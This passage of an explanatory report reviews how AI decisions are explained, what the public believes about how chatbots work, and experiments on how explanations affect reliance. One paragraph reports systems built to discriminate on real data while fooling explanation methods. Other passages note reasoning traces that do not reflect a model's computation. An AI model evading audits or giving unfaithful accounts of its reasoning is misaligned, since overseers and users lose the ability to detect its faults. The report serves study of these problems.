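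Testing at more hospitals would not reveal a misleading feature that accompanies the disease in all of them. Suppose radiographers everywhere positioned sick patients differently from healthy ones. A network that recognized the position would then predict as well as one that recognized the disease. To tell the two apart, researchers would need a sick patient in the position usual for healthy ones, and they would have to know to look for that case or create it. Oh and Jin conclude that explanations of this kind can suggest hypotheses about the world but can't establish them without outside evidence.

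This extends Sullivan's earlier point about link uncertainty to the case of a perfect explanation. The argument is weaker when researchers are studying the system itself. The explanations of the X-ray networks were of little use for learning about COVID-19 but very useful for finding out that the networks were unfit for hospitals.

### Five tests for an approximation

These arguments suggest judging an approximate explanation by its purpose, domain, error, stability and agreement with other methods. Schuster and Boge (2025) give criteria for stability and agreement in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, starting from the problem that there is usually no correct explanation to compare with. The lender's score is an exception because its formula is known, so we can use it to check what these tests do and don't detect.

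Whether an approximate explanation is good enough depends on its purpose. The surrogate 2 + (x − 2) + 2(y − 1) suits an applicant who wants to know how small changes would affect their score. If they want to know why their score is higher than someone else's, SHAP is suitable as long as the explanation specifies who that other person is. The counterfactual is suitable if they want to know what would get them the loan. None of the three can show that people with less debt are more likely to repay, because they explain the formula rather than how borrowers behave.

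**Domain.** If the debt changes by up to €2,000 and the irregularity by up to 0.1, the surrogate's error is at most 0.02. The surrogate is exact for any change in just one of them. But every score in that range is above 1.5, so the range is too narrow for an applicant who hopes to get the loan by improving both a little. At (1.7, 0.85), which would be enough, the surrogate gives 1.40 and the true score is 1.445. Whether a domain is large enough therefore depends on the purpose. Rao's short local explanations have the same limitation, since a small neighbourhood may not contain the change that matters.

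One common measure of an explanation's error, called infidelity, is the average squared difference between the change it predicts in the model's output and the actual change. For the surrogate, that difference is the product of the changes in x and y. If these changes are independent and typically about 0.1, the typical error is 0.01. If they are typically about 1, the typical error is 1, half the applicant's score. The surrogate's weights are the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the weights alone how far to trust them.

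Developers should measure an explanation's error on realistic inputs. LIME and some versions of SHAP query a system with combinations of features that rarely occur, and Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can exploit this. They built systems that discriminated when given real people's data but not when given the artificial inputs, so the explanations did not reveal the discrimination.

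**Stability.** Schuster and Boge require a method to give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. The second requirement rules out methods that always give the same explanation. Some methods that highlight parts of an image come close to doing so, producing strikingly similar pictures for a trained network and one with random weights. Rudin shows nearly identical pictures explaining why a photograph might contain a husky and why it might contain a flute.

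The lender's surrogate passes the first half. Its weights for debt and irregular income are y and x, so they change from 1 and 2 at (2, 1) to 1.1 and 2.2 at (2.2, 1.1). The second half is harder to satisfy with a single explanation. Another lender might use the formula x + 2y − 2, in which the two features don't interact, and its surrogate at (2, 1) would be the same. A second explanation at (4, 3) distinguishes the lenders, because the weights there are 3 and 4 for the first lender and still 1 and 2 for the other.

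Schuster and Boge also want different methods with the same goal to agree, but only after each has passed the test of stability, since unreliable methods can agree by accident. In the lender's case, the surrogate's weights have to be multiplied by each input's distance from the reference before they can be compared with SHAP's credits, because a weight is a rate of change and a credit is a share of a difference. With (0, 0) as the reference, the surrogate's weights of 1 and 2 become 2 and 2, which is twice SHAP's credits of 1 and 1, because (0, 0) is far outside the surrogate's domain. With (1.8, 0.9) as the reference, the surrogate gives 0.20 and 0.20 and SHAP gives 0.19 and 0.19. In this example, the two methods agree wherever the surrogate is accurate, and a large disagreement is a sign that someone has used the surrogate too far from the original case.

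Schuster and Boge let the tolerances depend on the context, and acknowledge that consistent explanations can still be wrong. They regard their criteria as necessary for trust, and say future experiments will have to show how well meeting these criteria predicts a correct explanation. For a real network, somebody also has to measure the domain and the error, which takes many extra runs and a decision about which inputs are realistic. Sarpong and Commey ask for much of this information in their checklist for published explanations, including the reference, the number of samples and the known ways the method fails.

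A good explanation for the rejected applicant could still be short. If their income stays the same, each €1,000 of debt adds 0.1 to the score, and with a debt of €15,000 they would have got the loan. Both statements are exact, but the explanation must include the condition about income. If the applicant pays off the €5,000 by taking casual work that raises the irregularity of their income to 1.2, the new score will be 1.8, and the lender will reject them again.

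## What do members of the public believe about how AI works?

A rejected loan applicant who receives an explanation will interpret it using the ideas they already have about what the lender's computer does. Pollsters usually ask people whether they use, like or fear AI. Fewer have asked how people think it works, but the available polls, interviews and tests agree on several points.

### What happens when someone asks a chatbot a question

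The most direct evidence is an August 2025 poll of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research. The sample was weighted to represent the population, and the margin of error was 3.2 percentage points. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an independent analysis of the published data, reports that 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. People did much worse on questions about how chatbots produce that text.

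| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What is the AI doing when it responds? | Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | Guessing what words should come next, based on learned patterns | 28% |
| | Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| | Nothing, because a person in the background writes each answer | 6% |
| How did it learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text | 39% |
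| | Programmers wrote down rules | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |

Most respondents probably weren't guessing, even though the 28% who chose the next-word answer are barely more than the 25% expected if everyone had picked one of the four answers at random. If guessers choose each answer equally often, at most 24% of respondents were guessing, because only 6% chose the human writer. At least 39% would then really have had a database in mind, and at least 22% next-word prediction. This estimate is rough, since even a guesser may find a hidden human writer implausible.

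Experience with chatbots made little difference to how people answered this question. Among regular users, 27% chose the next-word answer and 44% chose the database. But frequent users, college graduates and younger people did better on the question about how AI learns to write.

The poll also asked what it means for an AI to "hallucinate". About half (51%) knew it means making things up, while 21% thought the AI creates images in its mind and 18% thought too many questions have overwhelmed it. The question partly tests vocabulary, since someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a book may never have heard the technical term for it. The share of the public who don't know AI can make things up may therefore be smaller than the half reported in the analysis.

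The database answer isn't entirely wrong either. Many chatbots now search the web before they reply, so a respondent who had seen one cite its sources had a good reason to choose that answer. The language model itself has no table of exact answers to consult, so the answer describes it poorly, but it describes some products built around the model better.

### Folk theories and what they lead people to expect

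*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) uses "folk theories" to mean the informal explanations that people use to make sense of a technology and decide what to do with it. Experts have them too. Interviewers have found several among chatbot users, and these would lead people to expect different things.

In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), eight participants thought of ChatGPT as a "super searcher" that looks for keywords on the internet or in a database and combines what it finds. Six had a theory closer to next-word prediction, and four saw little more than a message going in and an answer coming out, which the study calls "magic". In other interviews reported in *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024), four participants described ChatGPT as a tool for mining or scraping data. These samples are too small to show how common each theory is, but the popularity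 of the search theory fits the later poll.

People who think a chatbot looks things up may reasonably expect every answer to have a source and every reference to exist. They may blame a wrong answer on a bad web page when the model invented it. One participant who held this view also believed that users' conversations become part of ChatGPT's knowledge base, which would mean that a secret typed by one person could appear in an answer to someone else.

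That belief conflates three kinds of memory that Lin distinguishes. The weights don't change during a conversation. The model can use earlier messages only while the product includes them in its input. The company may also store conversations or user profiles outside the model, and may later train on them. The participant's worry therefore has some basis, but how serious it is depends mainly on what the company stores and reuses.

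Someone who believes a chatbot follows a script would expect it to fail on any question its programmers didn't foresee, and would assume an employee wrote any offensive answer. Most answers aren't scripted, but companies do sometimes override a model. Lin describes filters in the official app of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, that interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Training also changed how the model itself responds to such questions, so removing the filters would not remove all the censorship.

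A person who thinks of a chatbot as a mind may expect it to have stable opinions, to mean what it says and to know why it said it. That last expectation is unreliable, because a model's account of its own reasoning may not match its computation. Chatbots write in the first person, which encourages people to see them as minds. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) found in an experiment that the way others describe chatbots also affects this view.

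People who think of a chatbot as a parrot are mistaken if they expect only copied or bland text. Lin says that most output recombines patterns from many sources, and that blandness often comes from product settings. Even with the same model, a program that always picks the most probable word will produce more predictable text than one that sometimes picks a less probable word.

Focus groups by Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, suggest that people form folk theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", trying things out on a chatbot and drawing analogies with familiar objects. The search engine is an obvious analogy. In a user study, *How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (2023), some participants assumed that the chat was summarizing the same websites a search engine had shown them, and others said they had no idea where its answers came from. People also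 use chatbots like search engines. In a January 2025 survey by Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a research centre at Elon University, 68% of the American users asked said they had used language models to find facts quickly.

Local experience can also shape these theories. Before a lesson described in *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), some students attributed a model's strange text to web searches or to bad translation from English into Finnish, an explanation unlikely to occur to an English speaker. Across 162 pairs of tests, mentions of such misconceptions fell from 37 to 10 after the students trained a small model.

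### Metaphors for AI

Multiple-choice questions can suggest a theory that the respondent didn't have. To avoid this, *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) asked people to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ..." in their own words. The study collected 11,790 usable answers from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024, with a new group of about 1,000 people in each of twelve months. Software grouped similar answers, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 common metaphors.

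| Metaphor | Share | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear trend |
| Brain | 10% | No clear trend |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose |
| Robot | 8% | Rose |
| Computer | 7% | Fell |
| Library | 5% | No trend reported in the text |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | Rose |
| God | 1% | Rose |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear trend |

Search engines and libraries together account for only about 14% of the answers, while 45% of respondents in the 2025 poll chose the database. The two results may still be consistent, because a person who calls AI a tool or an assistant may also believe that it looks up its answers but not mention this unless asked.

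Cheng and colleagues measured how far a metaphor treats AI as human by having a language model compare the probability of "he" or "she" with that of "it" in place of "AI". The teacher metaphor counts as human-like because "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher". Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and a separate measure of warmth rose by 41%, while perceived competence fell by 8%.

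The rise shows that people's language changed, but it is weaker evidence that more people believe AI has a mind. One participant compared AI to a professor "because it always has the answer", which is closer to the library theory than to a claim about consciousness. The instructions also told participants that accuracy was not the point. Still, teenagers use similar language. In *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students*, one student compared generative AI to a friend who is always there, and another to a psychologist who analyses what people tell it.

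Women and non-binary people used more human-like metaphors for AI than men did, but described it as less warm and less competent and trusted it less. People of colour more often compared AI to a genie or a god and trusted it more, whereas white participants more often compared it to a search engine. Older participants chose "friend" more often and trusted AI more, although earlier research had found that trust declines with age. The gender difference in attitudes also appears outside the United States. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) found British men consistently more positive than women.

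People's metaphors for AI modestly predict how much they trust it. Cheng and colleagues found that demographic differences and frequency of use explained 12% of the variation in trust, and that adding the metaphors with their measured warmth, competence and human-likeness raised this to 21%. They asked each person only once, so they can't tell whether seeing AI as a friend makes people trust it or people who already trust it choose friendlier comparisons.

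People mean different things by "AI". When Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 which technology first comes to mind, about three in ten named chatbots and about one in ten named robots or science fiction. People asked how AI works may therefore be describing different technologies.

### Self-rated and tested knowledge

In an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, most people said they had basic or working knowledge of AI, and few claimed advanced knowledge. Until recently, researchers relied heavily on such self-ratings, which are easy to collect. A review completed in 2024 found 16 scales for measuring knowledge of AI, of which 13 asked people to rate themselves and three tested what they knew.

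Self-ratings are almost useless as a substitute for a test. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, combined three studies in which the same people rated their own knowledge and took a test, and found a correlation of only 0.055 between the two. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 52% of people who rate themselves in the top half would also score in the top half, compared with 50% by chance.

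One of the tests is the AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS), which Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025) present in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*. They collected 282 questions from earlier tests and online courses, tested 107 of them on 514 German speakers and kept 51. The questions cover applying, creating, detecting and understanding AI, as well as ethics and generative AI. Scores correlated at 0.58 with another knowledge test but only 0.04 with self-ratings. A correlation of 0.58 means that about 70% of people in the top half on one test would be in the top half on the other. The two tests therefore measure something in common that the self-ratings don't measure.

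The evidence is narrower than the combined sample of 2,765 people suggests, because all three studies come from one research programme, used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire and tested German speakers. The largest also reports a correlation and a significance level that are inconsistent with each other. In the smallest, with 120 people, the correlation was 0.21. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, also found a mismatch between teachers' confidence and their knowledge. Verí reports that the correlations between different parts of that study's two measures ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. These results are somewhat higher, but even 0.24 is too low to infer a particular person's knowledge from their confidence.

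Some of the mismatch may arise because the questionnaires and tests cover different things. A person who says they can use AI well may be right and still not know how it learns. However, a small study of the GLAT, a test of generative AI knowledge, suggests that tested knowledge is also the better guide to practical skill. GLAT scores predicted performance on chatbot tasks better than people's ratings of their own ability with ChatGPT did.

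A 12-question version of AICOS gives the best available figures for a general population. Among 2,131 German speakers, the median score was 8 out of 12, with scores of 4 and 11 marking roughly the bottom and top 15%. These results aren't comparable with the American poll's, though they sound better. Most of the six areas the short test covers don't concern how AI works, so a person could score well and still believe that a chatbot looks up its answers.

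### Does a wrong theory lead to misplaced trust?

*How do people think AI works?* suggests that people who believe chatbots look up answers in a database will trust them too much, because they think the answers are verified facts. This is plausible, but Americans as a whole are more wary than it implies. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll (2026), 51% said they used AI for research, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time, while 49% chose "only some of the time" and 27% "hardly ever".

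Surveys appear to show more trust in AI in Britain than in the United States, but the difference may come mostly from their wording. Enock and Margetts report that between 63% and 70% of British respondents trusted the accuracy of information from language models at least somewhat, on subjects including health, elections and the law. The American figure is also 70% if "some of the time" counts as trusting somewhat.

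National totals can't show whether the people who think AI looks up answers in a database are also the ones who trust it most. Even if they are, education or age might explain both the belief and the trust. A mistaken belief could also make someone more careful. For example, a user who thinks a chatbot summarizes web pages, and who distrusts web pages, may check everything it produces. Someone who correctly answers that chatbots predict the next word may only have heard the phrase, and may never check anything.

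The closest evidence comes from a test of 800 internet users in Israel, which Verí summarizes. People who knew more about how claims are justified and about AI's place in society tended to trust generative AI less. Understanding may make people more cautious, but people who already distrust AI may also read more about its faults. To find out whether wrong beliefs about how AI works cause bad decisions, researchers would have to change some people's beliefs and observe what they then do.

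### "It only predicts the next word"

The statement that language models predict the next word began as a description of how developers train them, and academics soon used it to correct the belief that chatbots work like search engines. In February 2023, an explainer published by the World Economic Forum (2023) warned against treating ChatGPT as a "super Google", because its developers designed it to write sentences that are plausible but not necessarily true. A month later, a search researcher wrote in Route Fifty (2023) that language models work out which word is likely to come next. Most Americans had evidently not heard this correction by August 2025.

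The statement accurately describes a language model's output. It also explains why a model can produce a fluent sentence about a book that doesn't exist, because the model assigns probabilities to the next word whether or not it has learned anything reliable about the subject.

Saying that a chatbot "only" predicts the next word is misleading, because producing one word at a time doesn't limit how the model chooses each word. The small transformers that Gross and colleagues studied also predict a next item, but they do so by finding the largest of four numbers. Developers also train chatbots further on people's judgements of their replies. This changes the same weights, so the most probable next word is no longer simply the one that would usually follow in text from the internet.

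A product can also do things that its model can't do alone. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which answers questions about genetics. It scored 0.83 on a test where language models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The model still predicted words, but some of them were commands to a genetics database. The program ran them and gave the results back to the model. A respondent who chose "looking up the exact answer in a database" would have been partly right about this system.

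The related slogan "stochastic parrots" has also lost its original context. Lin explains that the 2021 paper that introduced it criticized the size of language models, the origin of their data and the harms of synthetic text. The claim that models combine words without reference to meaning was only part of the argument. Many people now use the phrase as a complete account of what language models are.

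### "It is a black box"

Engineers call a device a "black box" when someone knows only what goes in and what comes out. The term accurately describes a commercial chatbot for the person using it, but not for its developer, who has the complete specification.

The phrase "black box" also doesn't separate secrecy from complexity, as Burrell does. Publishing how a system works might be enough to make COMPAS understandable, but not a large language model. The phrase also suggests that nothing is known about the inside of a model, when researchers have explained some circuits in detail.

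Researchers have done much to spread the expression "black box". Rudin used it in the title of a paper arguing against opaque models in courts and hospitals, and applied it to both secret systems and complex ones. Studies of public understanding also use it. Li and colleagues have it in their title, and Cheng and colleagues use it to explain why people fall back on intuition.

### "Nobody knows how it works"

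Taken literally, this is false, because people wrote the procedures that train and run a neural network. It would be fairer to say that developers know how to build and train a language model but can explain only a small part of what it does.

A news text reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) shows how readers can mistake a narrow claim about AI for a general one. It describes models that at first only memorized sums and then, after much longer training, learned to add. A researcher comments that there is no consensus about exactly what the models are doing. The comment is about this training puzzle, but the text also calls understanding how models "think" one of the biggest scientific puzzles of our time. A reader could easily conclude that scientists are baffled by AI as a whole, and that it thinks.

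Companies and journalists have contributed to this sense of mystery. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) examines how company websites, prominent figures in technology and the New York Times presented ChatGPT to the public. One theme was alarm about the uncanny side of chatbots, and another presented the technology as leading to either an apocalypse or a near-religious calling. Lin adds that computer science papers increasingly describe AI in human-like terms and that news coverage amplifies these descriptions, so some of the language that misleads the public starts with experts.

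People can also wrongly infer from the statement that nobody is responsible for what an AI system does. When an airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

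## How do simplified explanations change what people believe and do?

People's beliefs about an AI system matter most when they decide whether to rely on it. To study this, researchers explain the system to one group but not another, then compare how well each group understands it and how often each accepts its mistakes. In many of these experiments, explanations made people more confident but not much better at spotting errors.

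### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that participants in their study first rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of these work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their later ratings of the four were lower.

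People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so the illusion is more than general overconfidence. It may arise because people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that someone who asks "How does this work?" about a wireless speaker usually wants to know how to connect it, not how short-range radio works. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could easily mistake knowing how to use it for knowing how it works.

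Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for an illusion of understanding in people who receive explanations of AI decisions. They asked 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online workers to imagine they were private lenders. Participants saw 16 loan applications, each with a predicted risk of default and shading based on SHAP that showed how much each fact about the applicant had raised or lowered the risk. The predictions came from a vote among 100 decision trees, so the same fact could matter a lot for one applicant and very little for another. Participants felt they understood the model less well after the researchers tested their understanding.

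Self-ratings are therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation works, though many studies use them. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of their own understanding and trust. If the changes in the understanding ratings follow a bell curve, about 68% of people rated their understanding higher with the explanations than without them. But a persuasive explanation that taught people nothing could have had the same effect. Conversely, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, mentions an experiment in which showing people a model's inner workings improved their understanding but didn't make them feel they understood it better.

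Studies that test understanding find mixed results. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 1,150 people on methods that show which parts of an input influenced a decision. How much the methods helped varied widely across three realistic scenarios. A 2024 survey, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, cites a finding that people new to AI benefit less from explanations than experts do, but are more likely to be satisfied with them without good reason.

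### Clear models and unnoticed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people, that tested whether seeing how a model works helps people follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features (floor area and the number of bathrooms) or eight. For nearly all the apartments, every version of the model gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

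In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula. But they did not follow its predictions any more closely. On typical apartments, people would have been more accurate if they had simply copied the model's predictions.

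The formula also had a visible flaw. It added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this overestimate less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, had the same result.

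Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In their fourth experiment, half of the 800 participants saw a message beside each unusual apartment pointing out its odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants strayed further from the model's predictions, which were too high, and seeing the formula no longer put them at a significant disadvantage. This fits the researchers' suspicion, but the message also asked people to take the odd layout into account, so it may have helped some who had noticed the layout but weren't sure what to do about it.

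Transparency can still be useful despite these results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the misleading apartments by reading the formula and seeing where it would fail. Rudin's case for interpretable models is sound if an expert has time to look for such flaws before anyone uses the model, but weaker if ordinary users have to notice them one case at a time.

### Explanations of right and wrong advice

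*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI was more accurate than the people in earlier studies that had found explanations helpful. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87%. Anything that persuaded people to defer to the AI would have raised their accuracy, whether or not they understood it.

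Bansal and colleagues chose tasks that people and AI did about equally well: judging whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answering questions from a law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed each version of each task. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence were right 89% of the time. People who also saw an explanation of the answer were right 88% of the time, which was not significantly different. On the other tasks, adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy either, even when a person had written them.

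The averages combine opposing effects. Explaining the AI's answer tended to help people when the AI was right. When it was wrong, explanations lowered people's accuracy on the beer reviews and the law questions but raised it by 5% on the book reviews, possibly because the AI's mistakes there were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on it less.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with chatbot answers. They gave 308 American adults difficult yes/no questions along with answers attributed to a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

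| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People agreed more often with the wrong answers in the first row because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also made people less curious. Without an explanation or sources, participants said they would ask a follow-up question about 71% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. With an explanation, both figures fell to 28%.

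The net effect of these explanations depends on how often the AI is right. They raised people's accuracy by 11 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5 when it was wrong. If the same rates held for an AI that is right 90% of the time, explanations would raise people's overall accuracy from 63% to 72%, but people who copied every answer would score 90%. Explanations can therefore improve average accuracy by making people more likely to accept the AI's answers, which is dangerous if the remaining errors are serious.

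### Explanations without content

If people respond partly to the mere presence of an explanation, even an empty one should affect them. Researchers call empty explanations placebic, after the placebo in a drug trial. An example would be "We rejected this application because our system found it unsuitable."

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarizes several experiments with placebic explanations, which give no real information. In a study of a system that recommends healthy choices, they changed people's reported trust as much as real explanations did. In another, they strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. But in two studies, they had an effect only when people thought a human was responsible. In one, they increased trust only if they seemed to come from a person rather than a machine. In the other, they made human content moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators. People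 may be more willing to assume that a person has good unstated reasons than that a machine does.

Bad explanations can also make it harder to judge a system. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study of 60 people in which meaningless explanations interfered with their perception of how well the AI performed. The review also warns that user studies often produce conflicting results about how explanations affect trust, understanding and performance. Some people in some settings clearly respond to empty explanations, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that any explanation is enough.

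### Longer answers and confident wording

Most chatbot explanations have content, but people may still respond to features of the text that are only weakly related to its accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read a language model's explanations and estimate the probability that its answers were correct. They compared these estimates with the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. Participants could not see the model's probabilities.

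The models' internal probabilities contained useful information about how reliable their answers were, but their usual explanations conveyed little of it. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

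A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. For one model, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest versions only named the answer and stated how sure the model was. People were more confident in the long explanations than in the short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. But long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong. They rated the right answer as more likely to be correct 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the shortest versions. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. The effect of length may well persist, though, because it depends on the reader.

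A confident tone can also make readers less critical. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a picture, a short description of a moral situation, and an AI's verdict with its reasoning. Words such as "definitely" and "obvious" lowered the share of people who reported an error from 47% to 41%, while their trust in the system stayed the same. These percentages seem to include cases where the reasoning had no errors, so part of the drop may be people raising fewer false alarms.

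### Belief in a chatbot's account of itself

Many chatbots now display the text a model produces before its final answer, called a reasoning trace, or a summary of that text. People may take this for a record of how the model reached its answer, but it isn't always one. To benefit from a trace, readers at least have to notice when the reasoning is bad.

Park and colleagues inserted errors into sound AI reasoning to test whether readers would notice them. Readers reported an error 69% of the time when one step contradicted another, and 66% of the time when the AI had invented a detail, but only 39% of the time when a necessary step was missing. Since 16% also reported errors in sound reasoning, the true detection rate for missing steps was probably lower. Missing steps were also the most common fault in reasoning that the researchers collected from six AI models. People who missed an error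 trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied how traces affect people who can't check an answer themselves. High school graduates saw difficult science and math problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, and earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions.

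| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures don't support this, because people who saw traces accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of both. The sample is also small, with about 100 judgments of wrong answers in each condition, so chance alone could easily produce the difference of seven percentage points between showing no explanation and showing arguments for and against.

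Participants said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the trace. But a different model wrote that argument after DeepSeek R1 had answered, so it could not be a record of how R1 reached its answer. Participants seem to have rated how well the text justified the answer rather than how well it explained the way the model produced it. Palod and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier study, in which people who saw one explanation at a time found answers with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as answers with genuine ones.

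### Which remedies improve accuracy?

The experiments tested several remedies. A remedy can make people more cautious without making them more accurate, because they may start to reject good advice as well as bad.

| Remedy | Effect on trust or confidence | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Links to sources (Kim and colleagues) | Confidence rose, but less for wrong answers | Rose by 6 points when the AI was right and 10 when it was wrong |
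| Wording that matches the model's confidence (Steyvers and colleagues) | Confidence moved closer to the true odds | People's own answers did not improve |
| Arguments for two answers (Bansal and colleagues) | Little difference in how useful people found the AI | No significant gain |
| Warning about unusual cases (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | Followed the model less closely on those cases | Estimates improved on those cases |

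Links to sources have the best evidence, although 189 of the 308 participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not, but people who chose to click may have been more careful to begin with. The links also led to real and relevant pages, which chatbots don't always provide. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection, raising agreement with wrong answers from 68% to 77%. Adding links to a chatbot that normally explains its answers may therefore help less than the table suggests.

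People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself, for example by giving population figures that disproved the answer. They agreed with 70% of these answers, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Only three explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers had not planned them, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

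When an AI states its uncertainty, people's trust changes more than their accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which a model's wording matched its internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a doubtful answer. In these cases, people were better at telling which answers were likely to be right, but their own answers were no more accurate. They knew little about the subjects themselves. When they overruled the AI in the multiple-choice experiments, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look it up or ask an expert, which these participants could not do.

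Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which showing people an AI's numerical confidence scores brought their trust closer to the AI's reliability but didn't improve their decisions. In a test of visual reasoning, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that most of the gain in accuracy came from seeing the AI's prediction, not from the support added to it. Showing probabilities had the highest average score among the added forms of support, but the differences were not statistically significant.

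Another proposal is to make people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's answer, but the kind of judgment matters. In the first two apartment experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, and those who saw its formula still missed its mistakes more often than those who didn't. In the third, 1,000 participants estimated each price themselves before learning anything about the model, and this disadvantage disappeared. Every participant in that experiment made an estimate first, so it didn't directly test the remedy. Palod and colleagues also cite a comparison of several interventions for advice from language models. The interventions reduced reliance on wrong advice but did not make reliance more appropriate overall.

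The evidence that short lessons change people's beliefs is stronger than the evidence that they improve people's decisions. The Finnish students who trained a small language model expressed fewer misconceptions afterwards, but this doesn't show that they would catch more of a chatbot's mistakes. An experiment could test this by teaching half of a group how a model works, then asking everyone to judge the same mix of right and wrong answers.

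### Illusions of understanding among scientists

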